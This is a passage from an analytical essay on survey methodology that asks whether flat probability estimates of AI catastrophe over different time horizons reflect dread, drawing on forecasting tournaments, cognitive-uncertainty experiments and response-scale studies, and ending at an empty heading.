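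The experts' timing was also consistent. They gave the smaller event a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and thought that if it did, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. That implies a 31% chance by 2035, and a risk of about 4% a year both before and after 2035.

The public's lower answer does not suggest that dread was inflating it, though this event may not arouse much dread. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which members of the public may not have thought of. The institute's published highlights give catastrophe estimates only for experts, so they don't show whether the public's estimates for the two events differed as much as the experts' did.

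### Extinction and catastrophe in the 2022 tournament

The institute ran an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures reflect views at that time. The 169 participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely moved the specialists and superforecasters towards each other's views.

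Rose Hadshar's account, written with the institute, gives the medians for AI. "Catastrophe" meant more than 10% of people dying within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people being left.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction divided by catastrophe | 6% | 22% | 25% |
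| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction divided by catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 18% |

Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that engineered diseases, nanobots or attacks on supply chains could kill them. The experts' ratio of 25% for 2100 is far below what Soares's view implies and close to the lowest ratio consistent with Greenblatt's view.

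The ratio also rises with the deadline in both groups. This could be because forecasters expect disasters to unfold slowly, or because they think AI built later will be better able to complete a disaster it starts.

The estimates for catastrophe rise faster than they would if the yearly risk were constant. At a constant rate, the experts' 0.35% by 2030 would become 3.3% by 2100, but they gave 12%. The superforecasters' 0.01% would become 0.1%, but they gave 2.13%. They apparently thought that AI would not be dangerous before 2030. Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

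Because the organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030, in which forecasters score better by predicting other participants' answers. This encourages forecasters to think about each date separately if they expect others to do so, but it doesn't reward being right about AI. The top-scoring fifth of each group separated the two outcomes even further. Their ratios for 2100 were 5% among superforecasters and 8% among experts, though the top fifth of experts was only five people.

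### When the arrival of AGI is given

In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 experts estimated the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070.

| | By 2100 | By 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 3% |
| Experts | 6% | 7% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and their estimates rose less with the longer time horizon. Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply that if humanity survives until 2100, its chance of extinction in the following century is only about 1%. Someone who thinks the danger comes with AGI and mostly passes within a few decades should give answers like these. The superforecasters' estimate triples over the longer horizon, which would fit a belief that the danger will last or develop slowly. Dread could also explain the experts' answers, but they were not asked how worried they were.

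In the tournament, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Hadshar notes that the same people more than quadrupled their estimate when they later assumed AGI by 2070. But the later question did not limit extinction to AI, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%. The wider wording could therefore account for the whole increase.

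### Adding up the tournament's separate risks

The tournament also allows a rough check of whether forecasts for separate causes add up to the forecast for any cause. Superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI, 1.8% from diseases and 0.05% from other natural hazards, a total of about 8%. Asked separately about a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 9.05%. For extinction, the separate causes add up to 0.47%, and the forecast for any cause was 1%. In both cases the forecast for any cause is higher than the sum, which is the opposite of subadditivity.

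Causes missing from the list and the use of medians may each explain some of the gap. Suppose each of three people gives 9% to a different cause and 0% to the other two. The median for every cause is then 0%, but the median for the total risk is 9%. Checking whether the forecasters' estimates were subadditive requires their individual answers.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts those answers to yearly rates. Converted back, the middle 90% of the nonzero estimates for AI extinction by 2100 run from about one in a million to 37%. Seven of the 163 forecasters, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. These seven saw no danger at all, so their estimates must also be zero for every earlier date and can't vary with the time horizon.

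One participant later recalled forecasters who rated an event as more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is worse than giving both dates the same probability. Another remembered equally baffling answers. These recollections don't show how common such errors were, and they don't concern AI in particular. But forecasters who make this mistake with the dates in front of them are probably being careless.

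### Skeptics and worried experts compare notes

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who thought the risk from AI was very low, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who thought it was high. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how they spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The median skeptic put 80 hours into the project and the median worried participant 31. These were their median forecasts at the end:

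| Harm caused by AI | Skeptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm within the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics thought about 12% of the huge disasters before 2100 would end in extinction or permanent collapse, and the worried experts thought about 63% would. These figures ignore the possibility that a slow decline could end in permanent collapse without ever killing 60% of people in five years.

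The people who saw the greater danger therefore gave answers that were closer together, as we would expect if dread influenced them. But the two groups also disagreed about whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and someone who thinks it would be easy should give close answers. Because the project separately identified this belief, which would justify the worried experts' ratio, there is less need to attribute the ratio to dread.

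Between the skeptics' estimates of 0.12% and 30%, the period became longer and the outcome less severe, so the jump doesn't measure their response to time alone. "Severe harm" included a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. Their 1% estimate for a disaster that kills 60% of people by 2100 is closer in severity. At a steady rate, that 1% would become about 12% over a thousand years, still well short of 30%.

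Their view of timing helps explain the rest. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. On the skeptics' view, most of the dangerous period lies after 2100. The 30% may also partly reflect uncertainty about the next thousand years, since many participants in both groups stressed how little they trusted their long-term forecasts.

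### Forecasts old enough to score

Nobody can yet check any of these estimates for 2050 or 2100. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, revisits forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also judged whether borders would change. All of those deadlines had passed by 2022.

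On average, the probabilities rose by 4 percentage points from the 5-year to the 10-year horizon, and by another 8 points from 10 to 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues call the forecasters "somewhat scope sensitive". Most of those who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years raised their estimates for longer horizons by less than a steady risk would imply.

The researchers told everyone that the chance of an event can never fall as the period gets longer, which must have prevented some reversals. But forecasters could only answer in steps of 10 points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so rounding must have hidden many small differences.

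The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to AI catastrophe in how much people dread it. The table compares their average answers with what a constant risk would imply, based on their ten-year answer.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 experts on nuclear proliferation | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
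| Steady risk | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| 23 other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Steady risk | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The experts' answers are close to what a steady risk over the whole century would imply, so a frightening subject need not produce flat answers. The other forecasters started higher and ended in almost the same place, so they seem to respond much less to the time horizon. Averaging explains part of this. If half of them had said 0% for ten years and half had said 26%, the average would be 13%. A steady risk of 13% per decade implies 75% over a century, but if each forecaster had correctly extended their own estimate, the average would be only 48%.

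Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and the correlation was stronger for estimates over a century (0.77) than over ten years (0.55). This suggests that forecasters' beliefs about how the world works shaped their long-range estimates in particular, although a frightened person might also be quicker to see deterrence as fragile.

Tetlock and colleagues argue that coherence and accuracy went together. The proliferation experts' answers were closer to what a steady risk would imply, and they also forecast proliferation better, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for the others. The evidence for the link is thin. In their own statistical analysis, expertise had no significant relationship with how closely people's answers followed a steady risk, and experts were no more accurate than anyone else on border changes.

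### Comparing dates without seeing them together

In all of these projects, forecasters could see the dates side by side. Joint evaluation tends to spread answers apart, as it did with the poetry books and the unpleasant noises. Many participants also had to write out their reasons, and organizers had chosen them for their expertise or their track record. The results show that such people can take dates and death tolls into account when they compare them. The results are weaker evidence that an expert does so when naming a single p(doom) in an interview. The institute could learn more by showing a randomly chosen part of its panel only one date.

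AI systems may offer another comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard of weekly forecasts from several leading AI models, which search the web before estimating the probabilities of various catastrophes. Researchers could ask a model the 2030 and 2100 questions in separate sessions, so that it answers each without any record of the other, whereas a person would remember the first question. But the models can find published human forecasts for both dates, so their answers might differ by the right amount only because the human forecasts do.

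### Steep estimates that were still wrong

The superforecasters of 2022 responded more strongly than the experts to both the deadline and the death toll, yet they were worse at predicting AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 tournament questions to be settled, it found that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI went on to make on four benchmarks, while experts had assigned 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that the pattern had continued, with superforecasters and the public underestimating progress the most.

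This doesn't show that the worried experts are right about catastrophe. Across the tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk. But underestimating the speed of AI progress matters for the time-horizon test in particular. A forecaster who was sure that AGI was sixty years away could give 0.01% for 2030 and 2% for 2100 and be consistent. If AGI arrived in 2029, the 0.01% would have rested on a mistake that comparing the two answers could not reveal.

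## Explanations of flat answers other than feeling

People can give nearly equal answers for a good reason, such as expecting one dangerous transition soon. If their other answers show that they hold no such belief, dread is still only one possible cause. They may doubt their answer, struggle with the response scale, misread the question or repeat a number they heard elsewhere. Any of these can produce the same pair of numbers as dread, but each should affect their other survey answers differently.

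### Doubting one's own answer

*Cognitive uncertainty* is a person's doubt about whether their answer is right. It differs from uncertainty about the world. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads doesn't know how it will land but has no doubt about the number. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction may suspect that they would have said 3% or 30% after another hour's thought.

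People who feel this doubt may move towards a number that seemed reasonable before they considered the details. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, describe the average result as

answer = λ × signal + (1 − λ) × default

The signal is the answer that the person's own thinking points to. The default is the number they would give without considering the details, and λ is the weight they put on their thinking, from 0 to 1. It depends on two variances:

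λ = σ₀² / (σₐ² + σ₀²)

Here σₐ² measures how noisy the person's thinking is, and σ₀² measures how widely the right answer might vary around the default. λ is a half if the two are equal and a fifth if σₐ² is four times σ₀².

Suppose a person's thinking points to a 4% chance of extinction from AI within ten years, a 24% chance within a century, and a 90% chance of an unrelated disaster, such as a deadly earthquake next year. If the default is 50%, they will answer as follows.

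| Weight on their own thinking (λ) | AI extinction within ten years | AI extinction within a century | The likely disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 24% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 27% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 37% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 45% | 58% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of someone who blends a feeling of 30% with calmer judgment, but the default comes from a different source. The last column can help distinguish the two sources. Doubt lowers high estimates as well as raising low ones, whereas dread gives people no reason to lower their estimate of a likely disaster. Enke and colleagues looked for this two-way pattern in 30 experiments and found it in 26. Less certain people gave higher answers than others where answers were generally low, and lower answers where they were generally high.

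In each of the 30 experiments, about 250 people made a series of decisions, usually eleven, while one quantity varied. After each decision, they said how certain they were that it was their best one. Few of the tasks were emotional. For example, people said what they would pay for different numbers of packs of pasta, or divided their time between training two horses. In 28 of the experiments, less certain people responded less to the quantity that varied, and in 24 of those the link was statistically significant at the 5% level. As doubt rose from 0% to 50%, responsiveness fell by a third on average. Eight of the tasks had a correct answer, and people responded too weakly in all eight. Enke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by ten in five tasks, but this made little difference.

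Doubt is the strongest rival to dread as an explanation because it predicts flat answers wherever people are unsure, and few questions leave people less sure than one about human extinction. It may also explain some of the evidence attributed to feeling. In one of the 30 tasks, people said how much society should pay for a vaccine that would protect different numbers of people from illness. The link between doubt and answers that changed little with the number protected was among the clearest in any task. Enke and colleagues suggest that doubt partly explains why people offer similar sums for benefits of very different sizes, as households did for the birds in oil ponds.

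The evidence on time horizons is weaker. In one task, people forecast the value of a $100 investment after different lengths of time. This was one of the four tasks in which doubt had no significant link to responsiveness. People who were unsure did respond less to delay when they said what a future payment was worth to them today, but those answers were preferences rather than forecasts.

The average effect of doubt, a reduction of one third, is also too small to explain the flattest answers. Ordinary forecasters in the Assad experiment raised their estimate by 1 percentage point for the longer period, when a steady risk implied a rise of 24. Reducing 24 points by a third leaves 16. In the most extreme of the 30 experiments, where people chose how much work to do at different rates of pay, doubt weakened responses by 87%, which would leave about 3 points. Doubt could have that large an effect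 on a question as hard as the fate of a government, but nobody measured the forecasters' doubt.

Those experiments measured doubt without changing it, so doubt and weak responses might share some other cause. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) made problems harder, for instance by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions. People became less certain, and their answers moved further towards the middle, which was 50% in the problems about beliefs. An algebraic expression is harder to use than a number but no more frightening, so difficulty alone can flatten answers.

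This explanation is weakened by the fact that nobody knows what default people use for AI extinction. Half of the AI researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave 5% or less, so a strong pull towards 50% can't have shaped their answers. Their default may have been much lower. With a default of 2% and a λ of a half, the person in the table would answer 3% and 13%. The gap is still 10 points, as it is with a default of 50%, but the century answer is now more than four times the ten-year answer, which few people would call flat. A researcher who can pick the default after seeing the results can fit almost any pair of numbers, so the default needs separate evidence, such as the same people's answers about disasters they know nothing about.

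To test for doubt, a survey should ask about it after every probability, not once at the end. When Enke and colleagues used each person's average level of doubt instead of their doubt about the particular decision, the average loss of responsiveness fell from 33% to 9%. The question should also be worded to suit rare events. Enke and Graeber asked people how certain they were that the correct probability lay in a window 2 percentage points wide around their answer. Someone who answers 1% could be sure that the correct probability is between 0% and 2% without knowing whether it is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. A better question would be how likely they are to double or halve their answer after a day's thought.

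Researchers could also make the AI question easier without making it less frightening, by giving some participants a simple calculator that converts a yearly risk into a risk over ten or a hundred years. If those participants' estimates differed more between time horizons than other participants' did, difficulty with the arithmetic must have been part of the reason for the flat answers.

### Rare events on a percentage scale

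Some people believe that extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely, and a percentage scale makes it hard for them to say how unlikely. Suppose someone's real estimates are 1 in 100,000 for ten years and 1 in 5,000 for a century. The second risk is 20 times the first, but as percentages they are 0.001% and 0.02%, and most people will type 0 or 1 both times.

A Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 American college graduates, run alongside its 2022 tournament, shows how much a question's format can affect the answers. Asked for percentages, respondents gave a median of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then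 asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". Their median estimates were 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause.

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although there is no reason to think people had become less worried. The original 2% was not a stable measure of public opinion either. Rethink Priorities reports that in its earlier research on extinction from AI by 2100, the median American answer was around 15% and the most common answer was about 1%.

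This is striking evidence that the format and examples affect the level of people's estimates, but it doesn't show that percentages flatten the estimates. Extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI, so we can compare the ratio of the two estimates in each format. The narrower estimate was 40% of the wider one in percentages (2% divided by 5%) and 50% in the follow-up (15 million divided by 30 million). If percentages had brought the two estimates closer together, we would expect the ratio to be higher in percentages than in the follow-up. Dividing medians is crude, and neither pair varied the deadline or the death toll, but the results look more like the coherent arbitrariness in the noise experiments, where people's prices started from an arbitrary level and then moved sensibly.

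The follow-up also changed the format and the examples, and people were answering for the second time. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the project, says that when his team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. A person who does this may mean "as unlikely as anything you can show me", and would presumably give the same answer for a decade and a century.

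Examples can raise estimates too. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. People may find it easier to rank dangers than to put numbers on them. If so, examples would help them express what they already believe.

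A survey could separate the causes by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples. Half of each group would estimate the risk over ten years and half over a century. If the ratio of the century estimates to the ten-year estimates were larger with "1 in X" than with percentages, even without examples, that would mean the percentage scale had hidden a difference.

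However, the "1 in X" format can also mislead, because a larger X means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is greater because 700 is the larger number. Respondents who made the same mistake would enter a larger X for the century than for the decade, so their answers would look reversed. Asking "how many chances in 10 million?" for both periods avoids this and still allows for tiny risks.

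Labels on a scale can flatten answers as well. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley in which the lowest answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". Someone who put the risk at 0.01% for one period and 1% for another would have had to choose the lowest answer both times. Someone who thought the risk was slight in both periods might have chosen 2 in 10 twice because of its label.

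People attach numbers to words even outside surveys. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%. If 15% is a way of saying "low", a person may give that answer for any period over which the risk seems low.

### Fifty-fifty, round numbers and equal shares

A person who has no idea how likely something is may say "fifty-fifty" and write 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found that suspiciously many people had answered 50. The excess appeared when people could write any number but vanished when researchers gave them a list of explicit options. Someone who uses 50% this way will give the same answer for ten years and for a century, because they know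 no more about one period than the other.

Experts may also say 50 when they mean "no idea". Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, developed two ways of correcting for excess 50s and applied them to judgments by specialists in groundwater pollution. Each method estimates how many people would have said 50 if they had seen a numerical scale, then spreads the surplus over other answers. This can correct the distribution for a whole group, but it can't identify which individuals meant "no idea", so it helps little in working out the ratio between one person's two answers.

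The specimen questionnaire has people type a number, which could encourage them to answer 50 when they don't know. Having them choose from a list of ranges instead would hide small changes. A good compromise is to show a line marked from 0 to 100 next to the box, since Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that an explicit numerical scale reduces the excess of 50s. The survey can also include a question about whether each answer was a real estimate or meant "don't know".

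Fifty-fifty answers can explain only a small part of any flatness among AI researchers, since most gave far lower figures. They are more likely to matter for the audience at the 2026 Harvard event, whose median answer before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range. People there chose from listed ranges, which may have discouraged fifty-fifty answers, but the middle range is still a natural choice for someone with no idea. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also recorded how confident people were in their estimates, so its data could show whether those who chose the middle range were the least confident.

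Rounding has a more limited effect. A person who rounds to the nearest 5% and believes two risks are 8% and 12% will answer 10% for both. But rounding can also push answers apart, since 7% and 8% become 5% and 10%. It can produce equal answers only when the real estimates are less than 5 points apart, or less than 10 if the person rounds to the nearest 10%. Rounding therefore cannot explain why someone whose beliefs imply 8% for a decade and 57% for a century would answer 10% for both. It matters most for people who see little risk, because their estimates may differ by only a few points even when one is many times as large as the other.

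When a question lists several outcomes, people may start by giving each an equal share. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described this bias in 2005, arguing that people adjust the equal shares to fit what they know, but not enough. If a survey asks people to divide 100 points among five levels of harm from AI, the worst of which is extinction, the default for extinction in the formula above is 20%. Someone with a λ of one half who would otherwise estimate 2% for ten years and 10% for a century will answer 11% and 15%.

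Equal division is easy to detect because it depends on the number of options. If another group sees only "extinction" and "no extinction", the default becomes 50% and the same person's answers rise to 26% and 30%. Shortening the list changes the answers by 15 points, while extending the deadline by ninety years changes them by only 4. Dread might depend on how a survey describes extinction, but there is no obvious reason for it to depend on how many milder outcomes are listed.

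### Overlooking the date or the death toll

Someone who reads quickly may see "AI" and "human extinction" but miss "by the end of 2036", and so give the same answer whatever the date. Similarly, someone who takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction will answer the extinction question twice, even if the survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

Many people fail to take in instructions even when they have been warned of a test. Enke and colleagues asked three comprehension questions before each of their experiments and excluded the 19% of people who still had a wrong answer on the second attempt. Those tasks were more complicated than a question with a date in it, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many people overlook deadlines. But it suggests that a survey with no checks will include a good number of people who misunderstood something.

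A minority of careless readers can make a group's average answers much flatter than most members' own answers. Suppose that four-fifths of respondents read carefully and give 5% for ten years and 40% for a century, while the other fifth overlook the date and give 40% for both. The averages are then 12% for ten years and 40% for a century, a ratio of about three, although the ratio for most respondents is eight.

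The spread of individual answers would show whether the cause was misreading or doubt. If people misread the question, some will give identical answers and others will give answers that are far apart, with few in between. Doubt should instead produce a range of moderately compressed answers. The survey can also check for misreading by asking, on the next page, which date the question specified and what was the smallest disaster that would have counted. If the people who remember correctly give well-separated answers and the rest do not, misreading is the likely cause.

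That check can't rule out feeling as the cause, because a frightened person may stop reading at the word "extinction" and so misread the question. Researchers could print the date in large type for a random half of respondents. If answers in that half vary more with the date, the flat ones came from people who hadn't noticed it, though the reason they missed it would still be unclear.

### Repeating a well-known number

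People who follow the debate about AI have heard many estimates of the risk, and may repeat one instead of making their own. Deferring to a better-informed person can be sensible, but it flattens answers when someone remembers the number and forgets the period or outcome it referred to. Some estimates don't specify a period. Hinton gave none for his 10–20%, so a person who adopts that figure has no basis for adjusting it to a decade or a century.

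Published estimates can also look flat even when everyone who made them was consistent. Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts with earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Two of these, by different authors, put the risk at 5%, one for the period up to 2070 and the other for the period up to 2100. A survey respondent who trusts both will report no added risk between 2070 and 2100.

There is little direct evidence of deference. Karger says that in the tournament's discussions, some participants supported their forecasts by citing someone else's figure. In one exchange, a superforecaster objected that the cited figure was just "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence. This shows that people used other people's numbers in arguments, but not that doing so made their own answers flat.

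If deference were common, answers would cluster at famous estimates, and the respondents who gave those answers could name their source. Researchers could also test for deference by telling a random group of respondents that a well-known researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 12% by 2100, then asking some of them the ten-year question and others the century question. People who defer carefully should answer below 12% for ten years, while people who repeat the number should answer 12% to either question.

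Answers might also move towards 12% because people had just seen it. Another group could therefore see 12% presented as a randomly chosen number, as in the anchoring check described earlier. The movement would be evidence of deference only if answers moved further towards 12% when it was presented as the researcher's figure.

### Survival and other familiar subjects

Most of these explanations apply to any subject, so researchers can look for flat answers on questions with known answers. Personal survival is a good example because death rates show roughly how likely people of a given age are to live another ten or thirty years.

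Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, and whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't really know. People who said 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Age and illness greatly affect a person's chance of surviving ten years, but the answers that people attributed to not knowing were flatter, in that they had weaker correlations with age, diseases and visits to specialists.

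This comparison is between different people, while the test for AI compares answers about different periods. A closer match would be to ask each 60-year-old for their chance of living to 75 and to 95. Anyone who lives to 95 has also lived to 75, so someone who says 50% both times implies that they are certain to reach 95 if they reach 75. Many people die between those ages, so the error would be obvious, whereas equal answers about AI might reflect a defensible view about when the danger will come.

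One's own death is an emotional subject, so flat answers about survival wouldn't rule out feeling as the cause. A less emotional question, such as the chance that a new refrigerator breaks down within two years or within ten, would be a better comparison. Repair records would show how far apart the answers should be. Suppose the records imply a 10% risk for two years and 50% for ten, and people answer 20% and 36%. Their answers are 16 points apart instead of 40, which is two-fifths of the correct gap. If the same people's answers about extinction are also about two-fifths as far apart as their beliefs about AI imply, then whatever flattened the refrigerator answers could have flattened the extinction answers too.

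### Patterns that would distinguish the explanations

The table lists what each explanation predicts and which survey change should make the answers differ more if the explanation is correct. More than one explanation may apply to the same person. For example, someone with no idea about the risk might both doubt their answer and repeat a famous number.

| Explanation | Pattern in the answers | Change that should spread them apart |
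|---|---|---|
| Dread | Flatter on frightening subjects than on equally difficult dull ones | Reducing the dread without giving information about the risk |
| Doubt about one's own answer | Flat on any hard question, with likely events rated too low as well as unlikely ones too high | Making the question easier, for example with a calculator |
| Percentage scale | Pairs such as 0% and 0%, mostly from people who see very little risk | Asking for chances in 10 million |
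| Choosing the lowest option | The same lowest answer for every version, falling when the survey offers a lower one | Letting people type any number, however small |
| "Fifty-fifty" | Exactly 50% for every version, from people who say they don't know | Showing a numerical scale and offering "don't know" |
| Rounding | Equal pairs at multiples of 5% or 10%, only where the beliefs behind them are close | Asking for exact figures, with decimals |
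| Equal division | Answers that depend on how many outcomes the question lists | Asking about each outcome in a separate question |
| Misreading | Identical answers from some people and well-separated answers from others | Printing the date and the definition more prominently |
| Deference | Clusters at famous figures, among people who can say where they came from | Reminding people which period and outcome the figure was for |

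## Deciding how strongly flat answers point to worry

Flat answers point to worry only if people who answer from feeling give them more often than other people do. The *likelihood ratio* measures this difference as how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here, the first explanation is that feeling largely set a person's numbers, and the second is that something else did, such as a belief about timing, doubt or a figure the person had read.

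An observer also needs a starting estimate of how likely the first explanation is, expressed as odds (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false). Then

odds after seeing the answers = odds before × likelihood ratio

Nobody has measured the percentages this requires, so the ones below are only illustrations. Suppose that 70% of people who answer from feeling give flat answers, and 40% of other people do. The likelihood ratio is 70 divided by 40, or 1.75. If an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a forecaster is answering from feeling, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.75 gives odds of 0.75, or a chance of about 43%. The flat answers have raised the chance that the forecaster is answering from feeling, but it is still below half.

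The 40% rate of flat answers among people who don't answer from feeling matters as much as the 70% rate among those who do, and it depends on who is answering. In a group that expects one dangerous transition within ten years, it might be 65%. The ratio of the two rates is then 1.08, and a flat answer raises the probability that someone is answering from feeling only from 30% to 32%. In a group that believes the risk is steady, the rate might be 10%, which makes the ratio 7 and raises the probability from 30% to 75%.

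A large likelihood ratio can also come from comparing hypotheses other than the ones at issue. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in the Harvard audience's estimates. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 35 changed their answer, 29 of them upward. The ratio compares the hypothesis that people tended to move up with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move up or down. Sound arguments and a frightening talk would both move people up, so the ratio between those two explanations could be close to 1.

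### Adding a dull hazard

A *comparison hazard* is an event that is about as hard to judge as an AI disaster but much less frightening. One example is a new technology making most of the world's undersea internet cables obsolete. Few people dread this, but it depends on inventions whose timing nobody can predict, and there are no statistics to look up. The refrigerator question described earlier has a known answer, but it is so much easier that a person could get it right and still have no idea how to estimate the risk of extinction.

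The researcher asks about the dull hazard over the same two periods. General confusion should flatten both pairs of answers, so it is a less likely explanation when a person is flat only on AI. Suppose that 50% of people who answer from feeling are flat only on AI, compared with 10% of other people. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and a starting estimate of 30% that a person answers from feeling rises to about 68%. The table shows the results for 1,000 people, keeping the earlier assumption that 70% of the first group and 40% of the second are flat on AI.

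| Answers | People who answer from feeling (300) | Other people (700) | Share who answer from feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on AI only | 150 | 70 | 68% |
| Flat on AI and on the dull hazard | 60 | 210 | 22% |
| Not flat on AI | 90 | 420 | 18% |

Someone who gives flat answers about both hazards is therefore less likely to be answering from feeling than the observer first thought. The ratio of 5 already accounts for the flat answers about AI, so multiplying it by the earlier 1.75 would count them twice.

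Comparing AI with a dull hazard can't rule out causes of flat answers that apply only to AI. An AI researcher may expect superintelligence by 2030 but have no similar belief about cables, or may know a famous estimate of extinction risk but not one of cable risk. If 40% of researchers who don't answer from feeling were flat on AI alone, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25 and the 30% probability would rise only to 35%. The comparison is more useful after excluding people whose answers to the follow-up question about later years show that their beliefs explain their numbers.

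The best existing model for such a comparison is *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), which analyzed a survey of 973 Americans from November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. People gave the percentage chance that each of eight events would happen to them within 12 months. Five events involved terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were routine, such as getting the flu. People who lived more than 100 miles from the World Trade Center gave somewhat lower estimates for terrorism (a correlation of −0.10), but location had no clear relationship with estimates for the routine risks (−0.03).

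The answers about routine risks suggest that people near New York weren't just gloomier about everything. But the difference between the two correlations is small, and fear isn't the only possible explanation, since terrorists might well return to the same city. The survey also asked about the average American's risks, and those estimates had no relationship with where the respondent lived. If fear had raised every estimate about terrorism, people near New York should have given higher estimates for the average American too, so their answers look more like a judgment about location.

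*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes a study by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman that matches a frightening hazard more closely with a dull one. The study compared radiation from nuclear waste with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into basements. People reacted the same way to nuclear waste whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, but they reacted differently to the same two risks from radon. The harm was the same for both hazards, so severity can't explain the result. However, the researchers gave people the probabilities and measured how threatened they felt and whether they intended to act. They also attributed the difference to outrage at whoever caused the risk, which is not the same as dread.

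### Asking about worry

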